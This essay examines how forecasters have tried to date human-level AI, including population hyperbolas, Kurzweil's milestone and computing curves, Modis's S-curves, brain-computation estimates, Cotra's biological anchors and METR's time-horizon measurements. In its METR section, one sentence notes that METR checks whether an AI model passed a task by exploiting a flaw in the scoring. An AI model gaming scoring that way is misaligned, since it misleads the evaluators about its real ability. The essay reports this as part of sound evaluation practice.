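Apart from the joke, the formula had an advantage over the milestone chart, whose singularity always falls around the year of writing. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used their formula to predict the date within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110, and Napoleon within 30. People centuries apart would have predicted roughly the same date, so the acceleration in population was real.

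Accounts of when the population stopped following the curve differ by about two decades. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, by the anthropologist and historian Andrey Korotayev, dates the change to the early 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the projections were fairly accurate until about 1993. Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still larger than the formula predicted in 1994, halfway to doomsday.

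These accounts are consistent if we distinguish the population's growth rate from its size. Population grew faster than the formula implied in the 1950s and 1960s, and by 1980 there were 4.4 billion people instead of the predicted 4.0 billion. The actual growth rate had peaked at just over 2 per cent in the late 1960s and then started to fall. The formula's rate kept rising and passed the actual rate in the mid-1970s, but the population stayed above the prediction for about twenty more years. A graph of growth rates would have shown the break in the trend long before a graph of population did.

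The world now has a little over 8 billion people, and its population is growing by less than 1 per cent a year. Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

People disagree about what the failure teaches. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), called it a cautionary tale about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) replied that Birchenall had missed the irony. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says von Foerster wanted to show that the trend could not last and that people should act before the planet's limits stopped it.

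Rocha's reading is more useful to forecasters. A hyperbola gives a deadline, sometimes quite a firm one, by which something must break the trend. Demographers pointed out at the time that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. The formula's doubling time drops below nine months in 2025, so the trend had to end by then, even if nobody could say how.

The predicted date still depends on the fit, and raising the exponent by less than a fifth delays it by more than seventy years. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?*, which includes an interactive version of the model, reports that an exponent of 1.17 and a doomsday around 2100 also match the population data reasonably well.

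### Hyperbolas in the history of technology

Kurzweil described his milestones as exponential, and Korotayev showed that they are not. He turned each gap between milestones into a rate, the number of milestones per year, and fitted a curve to the 27 that Kurzweil had taken from Modis:

milestones per year = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − year).

The formula gives about one milestone a century around 1829 and one every thousand years around the year 29, a pattern no exponential follows. Under Kurzweil's rule, the rate of major shifts doubles every decade, so the rate a thousand years ago would have been 2^100 (about 10^30) times lower than today's. The rule therefore can't describe the chart, though it may describe recent decades.

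Korotayev then repeated the exercise with a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had worked independently of Modis and from different sources. This time the hyperbola reached infinity in 2027 instead of 2029. In both cases it accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the rates.

That figure is less impressive than it looks. A numerator of about 2 means each gap is about half the time left before 2029, a pattern that people who make such lists tend to produce anyway. The rates also span many powers of ten, and almost any smooth rising curve gets a high score over such a wide range.

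Most of the milestones also have no bearing on the date. Moving the date at which the curve reaches infinity from 2029 to 2045 changes the formula's rate for the Industrial Revolution by about 6 per cent, and its rate for the invention of agriculture by less than 0.2 per cent. Nobody can date those events or measure their importance that precisely. The case for 2029 over 2045 therefore depends on three milestones from the twentieth century.

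Korotayev bases his forecast of a slowdown partly on population, whose growth began to slow some decades before the singularity its own curve predicted. The comparison is suggestive, but population growth slowed because parents wanted fewer children, and there is no sign of a similar fall in demand for inventions.

World economic output is a better measure than milestones because economists do not choose it to fit a story, though the early figures are very rough. The economist David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model to output data from 10,000 BCE to 2019 in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy.

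Roodman's main improvement was to let random shocks alter the economy's path itself. Von Foerster's method assumes a fixed curve with errors scattered around it, so a plague that lowers the figure for 1400 has no effect on the curve in 1500. In Roodman's model, a bad century leaves a smaller economy, which then tends to grow more slowly, and a good century has the opposite effect. The economy therefore reaches infinity in a different year in each run of the model, and the median year is 2047.

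Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy has been unstable over the long run, and that it would be a mistake to assume the steady growth of recent decades is permanent. He did not expect output to become infinite. Growth since the 1960s counts against the hyperbola, which required growth to speed up. World output grew by about 5 per cent a year in that decade and has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 2000.

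Population probably explains much of the change. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop weakened when richer families started having fewer children. Machines that do research could restore it, since a richer world can build more of them. But no such machine has existed before, so we can't tell from economic history how strong the new loop would be.

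### Modis: every curve is an S-curve

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, rejected both exponentials and hyperbolas. He argued that natural growth always follows an S-curve, because its rate depends on how much growth has already happened and also on how much remains. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly while there is grass to spare, and stop when they have filled the field. The formula is

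X = M ÷ (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))),

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time at which the curve is halfway there, and α sets the steepness.

Long before t₀, the S-curve is practically the same as an exponential. When the S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential it initially followed is higher by p ÷ (1 − p) of the S-curve's height. The S-curve reaches that height log2(1 ÷ (1 − p)) doubling times later than the exponential does.

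| Height, as a share of the ceiling | How far the exponential is above the S-curve | Growth rate, compared with the start | Delay, in doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 99% | 0.01 |
| 5% | 5% | 95% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 11% | 90% | 0.15 |
| 25% | 33% | 75% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 900% | 10% | 3.3 |

Modis calculated the same gaps and thought that most people would notice one once it reached 15 per cent, when the S-curve is at 13 per cent of its ceiling. That is optimistic for most historical data, because the data are scattered. Von Foerster's population estimates were typically 7 per cent away from his curve, and the price of computing differs by far more than that between machines built in the same year.

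The slowdown can then be abrupt. A quantity that starts out doubling every two years still looks exponential at 10 per cent of its ceiling, but it reaches 90 per cent less than 13 years later.

Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth must end eventually, but he thinks it won't reach the limits of matter and energy this century. He and Modis therefore disagree about how high the ceiling is. Modis argued that it is low because a growth process below about a tenth of its ceiling is too small to have a serious impact on society. A technology that already has such an impact should therefore grow by no more than about a factor of ten. He found that this factor was between 7 and 14 for American oil production, transistors on a chip, and world population.

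The logistic formula doesn't support this, because it has no term for impact on society. A technology could transform the world at a millionth of its ceiling. Modis's own forecasts also turned out badly. In 2012 he predicted that transistor counts would rise at most another eightfold. The Intel processor he was waiting for that year had 3.1 billion transistors, and a laptop chip that Apple released in 2021 had 57 billion, about 18 times as many. He also wrote that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population, but it has since passed 90 per cent.

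Ceilings are hard to estimate because the early part of an S-curve contains little information about them. For example, when Modis fitted an S-curve to population figures for 1900 to 2009, it levelled off below 10 billion. When he fitted one to the figures since the time of Christ, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion, around the year 2700. He gave the larger number an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent, which is far too small to cover the difference.

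### Adding S-curves together

Kurzweil's main defence is that computing has already been through several S-curves. Each technology, such as the vacuum tube or the transistor, improves rapidly and then levels off, and a new one takes over. In 2001 he expected flat chips to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend.

The total of many S-curves can be exponential, but only under strict conditions. Suppose each new technology has a ceiling ten times higher than the last one and arrives ten years after it. Performance then rises tenfold per decade and doubles about every three years. If new technologies start taking twenty years to arrive, the doubling time becomes six years. If one of them has a ceiling only twice as high as its predecessor's, growth nearly stops until the next one arrives. The argument therefore needs a reason to expect new technologies to keep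 arriving on time and to keep raising the ceiling by the same factor. Kurzweil argues that each generation of technology provides better tools for making the next, and he cites as evidence that computing had already switched to a new technology four times.

Modis replied that a series of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve. He calculated that the small curves last longest around the middle of the large one and get shorter as it nears its ceiling. So when new products or methods replace old ones more and more quickly, he takes this as a sign that progress is nearing its limit, while Kurzweil thinks it shows that progress is accelerating.

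Modis applied his rule to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had lasted longer than any other version, and its successors were lasting little more than half as long, so he concluded that the technology was between 69 and 80 per cent exhausted. But Windows 10 then lasted more than six years before Windows 11 replaced it, longer than XP had. This suggests that the lengths of the small S-curves are a poor guide to the ceiling of the larger one, although one bad forecast does not refute the idea of a larger curve.

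### Near-infinite speed by 1982

Transport has gone through successive technologies for longer than computing has, and its record is less encouraging for Kurzweil. In May 1961 the rocket engineer and science-fiction writer G. Harry Stine published "Science Fiction is Too Conservative", in which he plotted the speed of vehicles over time and found the curve heading straight up. Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, quotes his conclusion that manned vehicles would achieve "near-infinite speeds by 1982", along with his warning that it might happen sooner.

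In 1982, the crew of Apollo 10 still held the human speed record of about 40,000 kilometres an hour, set in 1969. That is roughly 1/27,000 of the speed of light.

Stine was right that speed had accelerated, as trains replaced horses, aircraft outpaced trains, and rockets outpaced aircraft. An observer in 1961 could have defended the curve as Kurzweil defends his, by pointing out that a new technology had always arrived when the old one levelled off. But no new technology arrived to continue the curve after the rocket. With the best chemical fuels, every extra three kilometres per second roughly doubles the ratio of a rocket's fuelled weight to its empty weight, so higher speeds quickly become impractical. Even a perfect engine could not have exceeded the speed of light, a limit physicists had by then known about for more than fifty years.

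Stine knew about the energy problem and addressed it with another curve. He wrote that by 1981 one man would control as much energy as the entire sun generates. Broderick called the results "idle curves" that joined four or five quite different histories.

In the same article, Stine estimated that the human brain had four billion circuits and thought that engineers might build a computer with as many by 1970 (Sullivan, 1996, *PREDICTION*). He was decades too early, but Sullivan credits him with foreseeing the exponential rise in computing power. The same method produced a computing forecast that was right in direction and a speed forecast that was absurd. The shapes of the two curves did not reveal that in 1961 speed was close to a practical limit and computing was very far from one. A reader needed to know about rockets and circuits to see this.

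### Checks on the choice

A forecaster can test a curve's shape by fitting it to the older data and checking how well it predicts the newer data. Kurzweil's 2001 formula can now be tested this way. It implies that the computing power a dollar buys would rise about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. A plain exponential through his later figures for 1939 and 2005 implies a rise of about 2,200-fold. The actual rise, by Kurzweil's count, was 11,200-fold.

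The double exponential gave 17.8 doublings and the plain exponential gave 11.1. The actual number was 13.5, so the plain exponential was closer, though too slow. This is some evidence that Kurzweil was right in 2024 to describe the trend as a straight line, and it removes the main reason he once had for expecting the line to steepen.

The test can mislead because a curve can be close to the right level while its growth rate is wrong, so it is worth testing both. In 1990 a forecaster with thirty years of new population figures would have found the hyperbola only 5 per cent too low and the other two curves more than 20 per cent too low. But the hyperbola was already failing, because it implied growth of 2.7 per cent a year when the real rate was about 1.7 per cent.

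Comparing how well different shapes fit the same data also helps, if the comparison is fair. A logistic curve will always fit at least as well as an exponential, because it has one more adjustable constant and can approximate an exponential if its ceiling is very high. Modis found that a logistic matched American economic output about three times better than an exponential, and concluded that growth would slow progressively from 2013. Instead, the economy grew by about 2.4 per cent a year from 2012 to 2024, up from about 1.8 per cent in the previous twelve years.

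When several shapes remain plausible, a forecaster can still calculate the date under each. The next table gives these dates for computing, starting from Kurzweil's figure of 135 billion calculations per second per dollar in 2023. The logistic row uses a ceiling of ten times that figure, following Modis's rule.

| Shape | A trillion calculations per second for $1 | 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000 |
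|---|---|---|
| Double exponential, with the growth rates of the 2001 formula | 2026 | 2053 |
| Exponential, doubling every 16 months | 2027 | 2076 |
| Logistic, ceiling ten times the 2023 level | 2029 | never |

The trillion is Kurzweil's threshold for human-level AI, and the three curves reach it within three years of each other. His date of 2045 for the Singularity is based on the larger figure. The fastest-growing curve reaches that figure in the 2050s, another reaches it in the 2070s, and the third never does, so all three miss 2045.

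For a threshold as distant as that, the physical ceiling matters more than how well the curve fits the data. A forecaster should identify the resource that will run out first and work out how much growth it allows. If the threshold is below a tenth of the ceiling, the S-curve delays the date by less than a sixth of a doubling time, which is under three months for computing. If the threshold is above the ceiling, the curve never reaches it. The 2045 forecast requires 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000, which is more than 700 billion times the 2023 level. A ceiling a billion times the 2023 level would therefore rule out that forecast but leave the one for 2029 unchanged.

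## Mark the human level on a curve of computing power

Kurzweil's thresholds for 2029 and 2045 both start from an estimate of how much computing a human brain does. Comparing machines with brains is the oldest way to place human-level AI on a curve. The method is attractive because the brain is the only thing known to produce human intelligence, so a computer that performs as many operations per second should be equally capable if somebody can find the right program.

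### Estimates of the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers already had programs that did part of its job. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he estimated that a robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million such detections per image, at ten images a second, so a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match it. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions per second.

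Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, because a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. Chess programs also became more efficient. By 2009, one on a mobile phone played at grandmaster strength while examining about 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million.

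Kurzweil based his estimate on connections between neurons instead. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^3 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure.

The most thorough estimate is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares four methods. The one he trusted most resembles Kurzweil's calculation, but it accounts for most neurons being inactive most of the time. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. If a computer needs between one and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 operations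 per second.

His second method, like Moravec's, scales up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate. Carlsmith gave it less weight, partly because the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. The third uses the brain's energy consumption to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. The fourth, which he discussed only briefly, works from how much information the brain's parts send one another.

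Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. He estimated how much computing power would be enough, and a machine might need far less, just as a pocket calculator does long division with a tiny fraction of the hardware that a person uses.

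### When $1,000 buys that much

Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and that of all human brains, which he put at ten billion, around 2049. He expected the price of a single brain's computing power to fall to one cent around 2037.

These dates come from the formula he had fitted to twentieth-century machines:

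log10 of calculations per second per $1,000 = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

For 2023, the exponent is 1.23 and 3.4^1.23 is 4.51. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives 16.0, which means about 10^16 calculations per second. The same steps give 10^9.4 for 2000, 10^17.0 for 2026 and 10^26.2 for 2049. The figure for 2000 is close to what a good personal computer did that year.

The research group Epoch AI has measured how much computing power buyers of AI chips got per dollar. It multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, because a chip can do more calculations per second when the numbers are shorter. In constant 2025 dollars, a dollar bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. Dividing these figures by 8 or 16 gives the number of 8-bit or 16-bit calculations per second.

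| Start of year | Kurzweil's formula, per $1,000 | AI chips, 16-bit | AI chips, 8-bit | Shortfall at 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 3.5 × 10^13 | 7 × 10^13 | 150-fold |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 9 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^14 | 630-fold |

The shortfall is growing because the formula implies a tenfold improvement over those three years, while the chips improved only two and a half times. The comparison also favors Kurzweil, because it uses chips designed for neural networks, low precision and the manufacturers' peak speeds, and leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer. Even Google's TPU v6e, the best value Epoch AI lists, falls short of the formula's 2026 figure by a factor of about 250, and that is at the price Google pays to have it made.

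Kurzweil's later data show a similar gap. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) notes that the best machine in his 2024 book, another Google chip, fell two orders of magnitude short of his prediction for 2023. He lists the chip at 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10^14 for $1,000, which is about an eightieth of what the formula gives.

But by 2024 Kurzweil had also lowered his estimate of the brain to 10^14, the figure Moravec had reached in 1998. Although the hardware was 80 times worse than he had predicted, his estimate of the brain was 200 times smaller. By his revised numbers, $1,000 did buy a brain's worth of computing in 2023, as he had forecast. Carlsmith's work gives good independent grounds for the lower estimate. Still, the date was right only because two large errors cancelled out, which is no reason to trust the formula for 2049.

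*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* defends the original curve. It argues that Kurzweil's trend continued with essentially no slowdown from 1900 to 2023, and that analysts who find doubling times of two or three years are underestimating future growth. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a calculation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 67 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers and nearly 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. A graph that counts 32-bit operations for old machines and 8-bit operations for new ones can therefore show a 30-fold gain without any improvement in the chips. Using shorter numbers is a real advance for neural networks, which work well with them, but engineers can't keep shortening numbers forever, because 8-bit numbers have few bits left to remove.

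Supercomputers came closer to Kurzweil's forecasts than cheap machines did. He expected supercomputers to reach 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by 2010, and the American machine Sequoia had that peak speed in 2012, using 64-bit numbers. This was partly because governments bought larger machines, and a curve of performance per dollar doesn't show that extra spending.

### How far an error moves the date

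Kurzweil said that even if his estimate of the brain's computing power was wrong by orders of magnitude, the date would move by "a relatively small number of years". This was true for the growth he expected. If computing power doubles every year, it grows tenfold in 3.3 years and a hundredfold in 6.6. Under his formula the doublings also come faster over time, so an error would move later dates even less.

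The real chips improved more slowly. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years from 2023 to 2025, so a tenfold gain takes between five and six years. The next table gives the date when $1,000 buys as much computing power as the brain, for various estimates of the brain's power. It calculates each date first with Kurzweil's formula and then by extending Epoch AI's trend at 8-bit precision forward and backward in time.

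| Operations per second | Whose estimate | Kurzweil's formula | Measured trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Carlsmith, low end | 2013 | 2019 |
| 10^14 | Moravec; Kurzweil in 2024 | 2017 | 2025 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, probably enough | 2020 | 2030 |
| 2 × 10^16 | Kurzweil in 2001 | 2024 | 2038 |
| 10^17 | Carlsmith, high end | 2026 | 2042 |
| 10^21 | Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 2037 | 2064 |

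Going from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second takes 13 years on Kurzweil's formula and 23 years on Epoch AI's measured trend. The 90 per cent interval for Epoch AI's doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, which puts the second figure between 19 and 31 years. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the brain does 10^13 or 10^17 operations per second therefore can't say which decade the hardware will arrive in.

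The slower doubling also weakens Kurzweil's forecast of a Singularity in 2045. On the measured trend, $1,000 will not buy the 10^26 calculations per second he requires for it until the 2090s. Letters from Prometheus forecasts that $1,000 will buy only 10^15 or 10^16 by 2045. Epoch AI's trend would give 4 × 10^17 by then, but Kurzweil's threshold is about 250 million times higher.

The price of $1,000 is arbitrary, though, and the choice of price affects the forecast date as much as the estimate of the brain's computing power does. An employer who pays a programmer $100,000 a year would accept a replacement that cost more than $1,000. At the end of 2025, AI chips capable of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, Kurzweil's 2001 estimate for the brain, cost about $114,000. Companies spent about $60 billion on such chips in the last three months of that year, enough to match half a million brains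 by his estimate or 100 million by Moravec's.

If human-level AI needed only hardware, it would have arrived by then on nearly any of these estimates. Carlsmith made a similar observation in 2020, when the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could already do 4 × 10^17 operations per second, above the top of his main range. He added that matching the brain also takes suitable software, enough memory and fast enough connections between chips. He had not estimated the memory or connections needed.

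### From running a brain to training one

Today's AI systems get their programs by training. A neural network starts with random settings, and a computer adjusts them using an enormous number of examples. This takes far more computing than using the finished network. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, which identifies what is in a picture. It needs about 10^10 operations to classify one image, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many.

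Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, therefore forecast when somebody could afford to train a brain-like system. Her 2020 report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. She was predicting "transformative AI", which is harder to achieve than a brain's worth of hardware. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined it as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling in two and a half years instead of about 25.

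An anchor is a guess, based on biology, at the total computing the training will need. The simplest is the computing that one brain does while growing up, which is 10^24 operations at 10^15 operations per second for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. The largest is all the computing that animals' nervous systems have done since they first evolved, on the theory that evolution was the training run that produced us. Nematode worms are so numerous that the report could ignore the computing done by all other animals.

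The anchors in between assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain and work out what training it would take. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

training computing = operations per second of experience × number of examples × seconds per example.

Suppose the network performs 10^16 operations for each second of experience and needs 20 trillion examples. If each example lasts one second, as it might when predicting the next word, training takes 2 × 10^29 operations. But a network learning to run a long project may get feedback only when the project ends. With examples an hour long, the total is 7 × 10^32, and with examples a year long, it is 6 × 10^36. Nobody knew which length was right, so Cotra gave some weight to each, and to the other anchors.

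She then estimated how quickly available computing power would grow, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and more efficient training methods. Her median date was about 2050.

One of the anchors, the computing a human brain does during an upbringing, has already proved too low in its simplest form. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. That is some twenty times the total for an upbringing at 10^15 operations per second, yet GPT-4 was well short of human-level AI. Cotra had expected something like this and assumed that machine learning would need considerably more computing than a child does.

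### What happened to the forecast for 2050

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). She gave it a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. AI had progressed faster than she expected, but much of the change came from her new view that AI might transform the world once it could do most AI research, without first mastering all of science. She also thought short training examples might be enough to train such an AI.

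Even 2040 now looks late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, traces most of the original error to Cotra's estimate of how quickly training methods would improve. She expected better methods to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the real figure was about three times. Her estimates of budgets and chip prices were close. Together, her figures implied that "effective computing", the amount of computing used in training adjusted for how efficiently the training uses it, would grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold.

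The gap between the AI of 2020 and Cotra's average anchor was roughly twelve powers of ten. Starting from 2020, effective computing would close that gap in 22 years, by 2042, if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and in 12 years, by 2032, if it grew 10.7-fold a year. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she did not expect even the slower rate to last.

She had taken her efficiency figure mainly from a single study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 network fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She slowed this to a halving every two and a half years, reasoning that researchers improve faster on narrow, well-defined tests than they would on transformative AI. That adjustment accounts for less than a third of the error. Even at the study's rate, efficiency would have grown only 1.7-fold a year. As Astral Codex Ten explains, later research found that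 efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become an easy task.

Cotra had said that this was the input she had researched least. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist used it as a secondary example in a broader complaint that the elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses. Nostalgebraist mainly criticised the assumption that Moore's law would continue, which has mattered much less. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research correctly guessed that efficiency would improve faster than the model assumed, and criticised the model for using single values instead of ranges. A wider range for efficiency would have given more weight to early dates. Cotra's model had put less than a 10 per cent chance on dates as early as today's median forecast.

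Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach because he doubted that biology could show how much computing power AI needs, and he expected researchers to find a new method that would make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten judges that this hasn't happened, since most of the progress has come from bigger networks and steady improvements. Yudkowsky was still right that 2050 was too late an estimate. He had argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find a better one first.

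Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* quotes another, later objection from a reader named David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had to estimate how much less efficient machine learning was than the brain, and settled on a factor of about 300, give or take a factor of ten, partly by comparing other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they could hardly measure the state of AI in 2020. He is right, but this has a limited effect on the forecast, because at the actual rate of growth, effective computing increases 300-fold in two and a half years.

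The length of the training examples also turned out to matter less than the growth rate, though it had looked like the largest uncertainty. Lengthening the examples from one second to one year multiplies the computing required by 30 million. That delays the date by 13 years at the growth rate Cotra expected, but by only seven at the rate that occurred.

When John Crox put the real growth rates into a later version of the model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, the date moved from 2043 to 2030. The result is less impressive because Crox made the correction in 2025, when many people already expected AGI around 2030. A forecaster who had entered the right growth rate in 2020 would have got an answer that seemed absurd at the time, and might well have changed something else in the model.

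### Where the software comes from

The central objection to all these forecasts is that people could have fast enough hardware and still not know how to write the program. Kurzweil agreed in 2001 that enough computing power was "a necessary but not sufficient condition". His preferred solution was to copy the brain's design by scanning it in ever finer detail. He also expected engineers to train large neural networks and let them read "all of the world's literature". Moravec replied, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI", so the software would follow once researchers had the machines.

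Copying the brain has contributed little to AI so far. Artificial neural networks borrow the general idea of neurons and adjustable connections, but engineers built none of today's leading models by scanning a brain. The largest brain whose wiring biologists have fully mapped is an adult fruit fly's, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with some 86 billion in a human brain. If AI had depended on copying the brain, the curve of computing power would have been a very poor guide to when it would arrive.

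Training worked much better. The systems that produced the mathematical proofs of 2026 are networks that were first trained to predict enormous amounts of text, which is close to Kurzweil's second suggestion. He also expected computers to read and understand text on their own by the 2010s, a few years before they did it well.

Good evidence also supports Moravec's claim about pacing. In 1964 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt told the young Kurzweil that his simple neural network would do much more if he stacked many layers of it. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without trying this. Researchers had the idea for decades, but they lacked the computers and data to make many-layered networks work well until the 2010s. The amount of computing a dollar buys rose 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016, by Kurzweil's count.

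But the falling price of computing explains only part of recent progress. Effective computing for training grew 10.7-fold a year, through a 3.6-fold increase in computing and a threefold gain in efficiency. Cheaper chips contributed only about 1.5-fold a year to the increase in computing, and bigger budgets and longer training runs contributed the rest. On a logarithmic scale, falling prices therefore account for about a sixth of the growth in effective computing, and Moravec and Kurzweil plotted only that part. Progress was faster than their curve because companies spent vastly more and researchers found better methods, and neither spending nor efficiency has to keep growing at the rate that chip prices improve.

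Trained networks also give a rough check on estimates of the brain's computing power. To produce each short piece of text, a network performs about two operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned). A network that uses a trillion parameters at a time and produces 50 pieces of text a second performs 10^14 operations per second, the same as Moravec's figure for the brain. The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their models, and writing is only part of what a brain does. Still, much expert intellectual work now seems to need no more computing power than the middle of Carlsmith's range, and possibly less.

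Machines and brains differ most in how they learn. A reader commenting on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* calculated that a brain running at 10^14 operations per second performs about 10^23 operations by the age of 30, a third of the number used to train GPT-3 in 2020. People also learn language from a few billion words at most, whereas large models train on trillions. Another reader objected that evolution had already done some of the training for people. The first reader replied that the genome is far too small to hold more than a rough outline of what an adult knows.

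The forecast depends partly on whether human-level AI has to be as large as a brain. Cotra had assumed that a network ten times larger needs about six times as many training examples, but in 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that it is more efficient to use ten times as many. If AI has to be as large as a brain, this means that training takes more computing power and human-level AI arrives later. However, one commenter suggested that brains are large because animals don't live long enough to see more examples. A computer can be trained on more examples, so a network much smaller than a brain might match it. In that case, DeepMind's finding means that human-level AI needs less computing power and arrives sooner.

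Forecasters have largely stopped trying to settle this. Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast from time horizons instead in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). The AI Futures Project uses the same measurements to estimate how much effective computing an Automated Coder will need, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

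## Mark the human level on a curve of measured AI ability

A forecaster who measures what AI systems can do doesn't need to know how much computing a brain does. But a lasting measure is hard to find, because AI soon gets nearly every answer right on most tests. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* explains that this makes ordinary scores hard to extend, because nobody can forecast the scores of the AI of 2035 on challenging tests that haven't been written yet. To put old and new systems on one scale, METR uses the length of tasks, and Epoch AI combines the scores from many tests into an index.

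### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average. For most tasks, METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful people's times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. METR then gives an AI model each task six times and checks whether it passed any by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

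The model usually succeeds on short tasks and fails on long ones, so METR fits a falling S-curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b).

Here t is the length of the task, b sets how steeply success falls, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80 per cent chance of success. If b is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of h. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours would then have an 80 per cent horizon of 10 hours and a 99 per cent horizon of 24 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

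The 40 hours in a 40-hour horizon is how long the tasks would take a person. The AI usually finishes several times faster. Its 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on METR's original set of tasks. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

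### The trend since 2019

The 50 per cent horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and about an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. METR's first paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and found the same 196-day doubling time for the whole period. The doubling time was shorter for recent models, at 131 days for those released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

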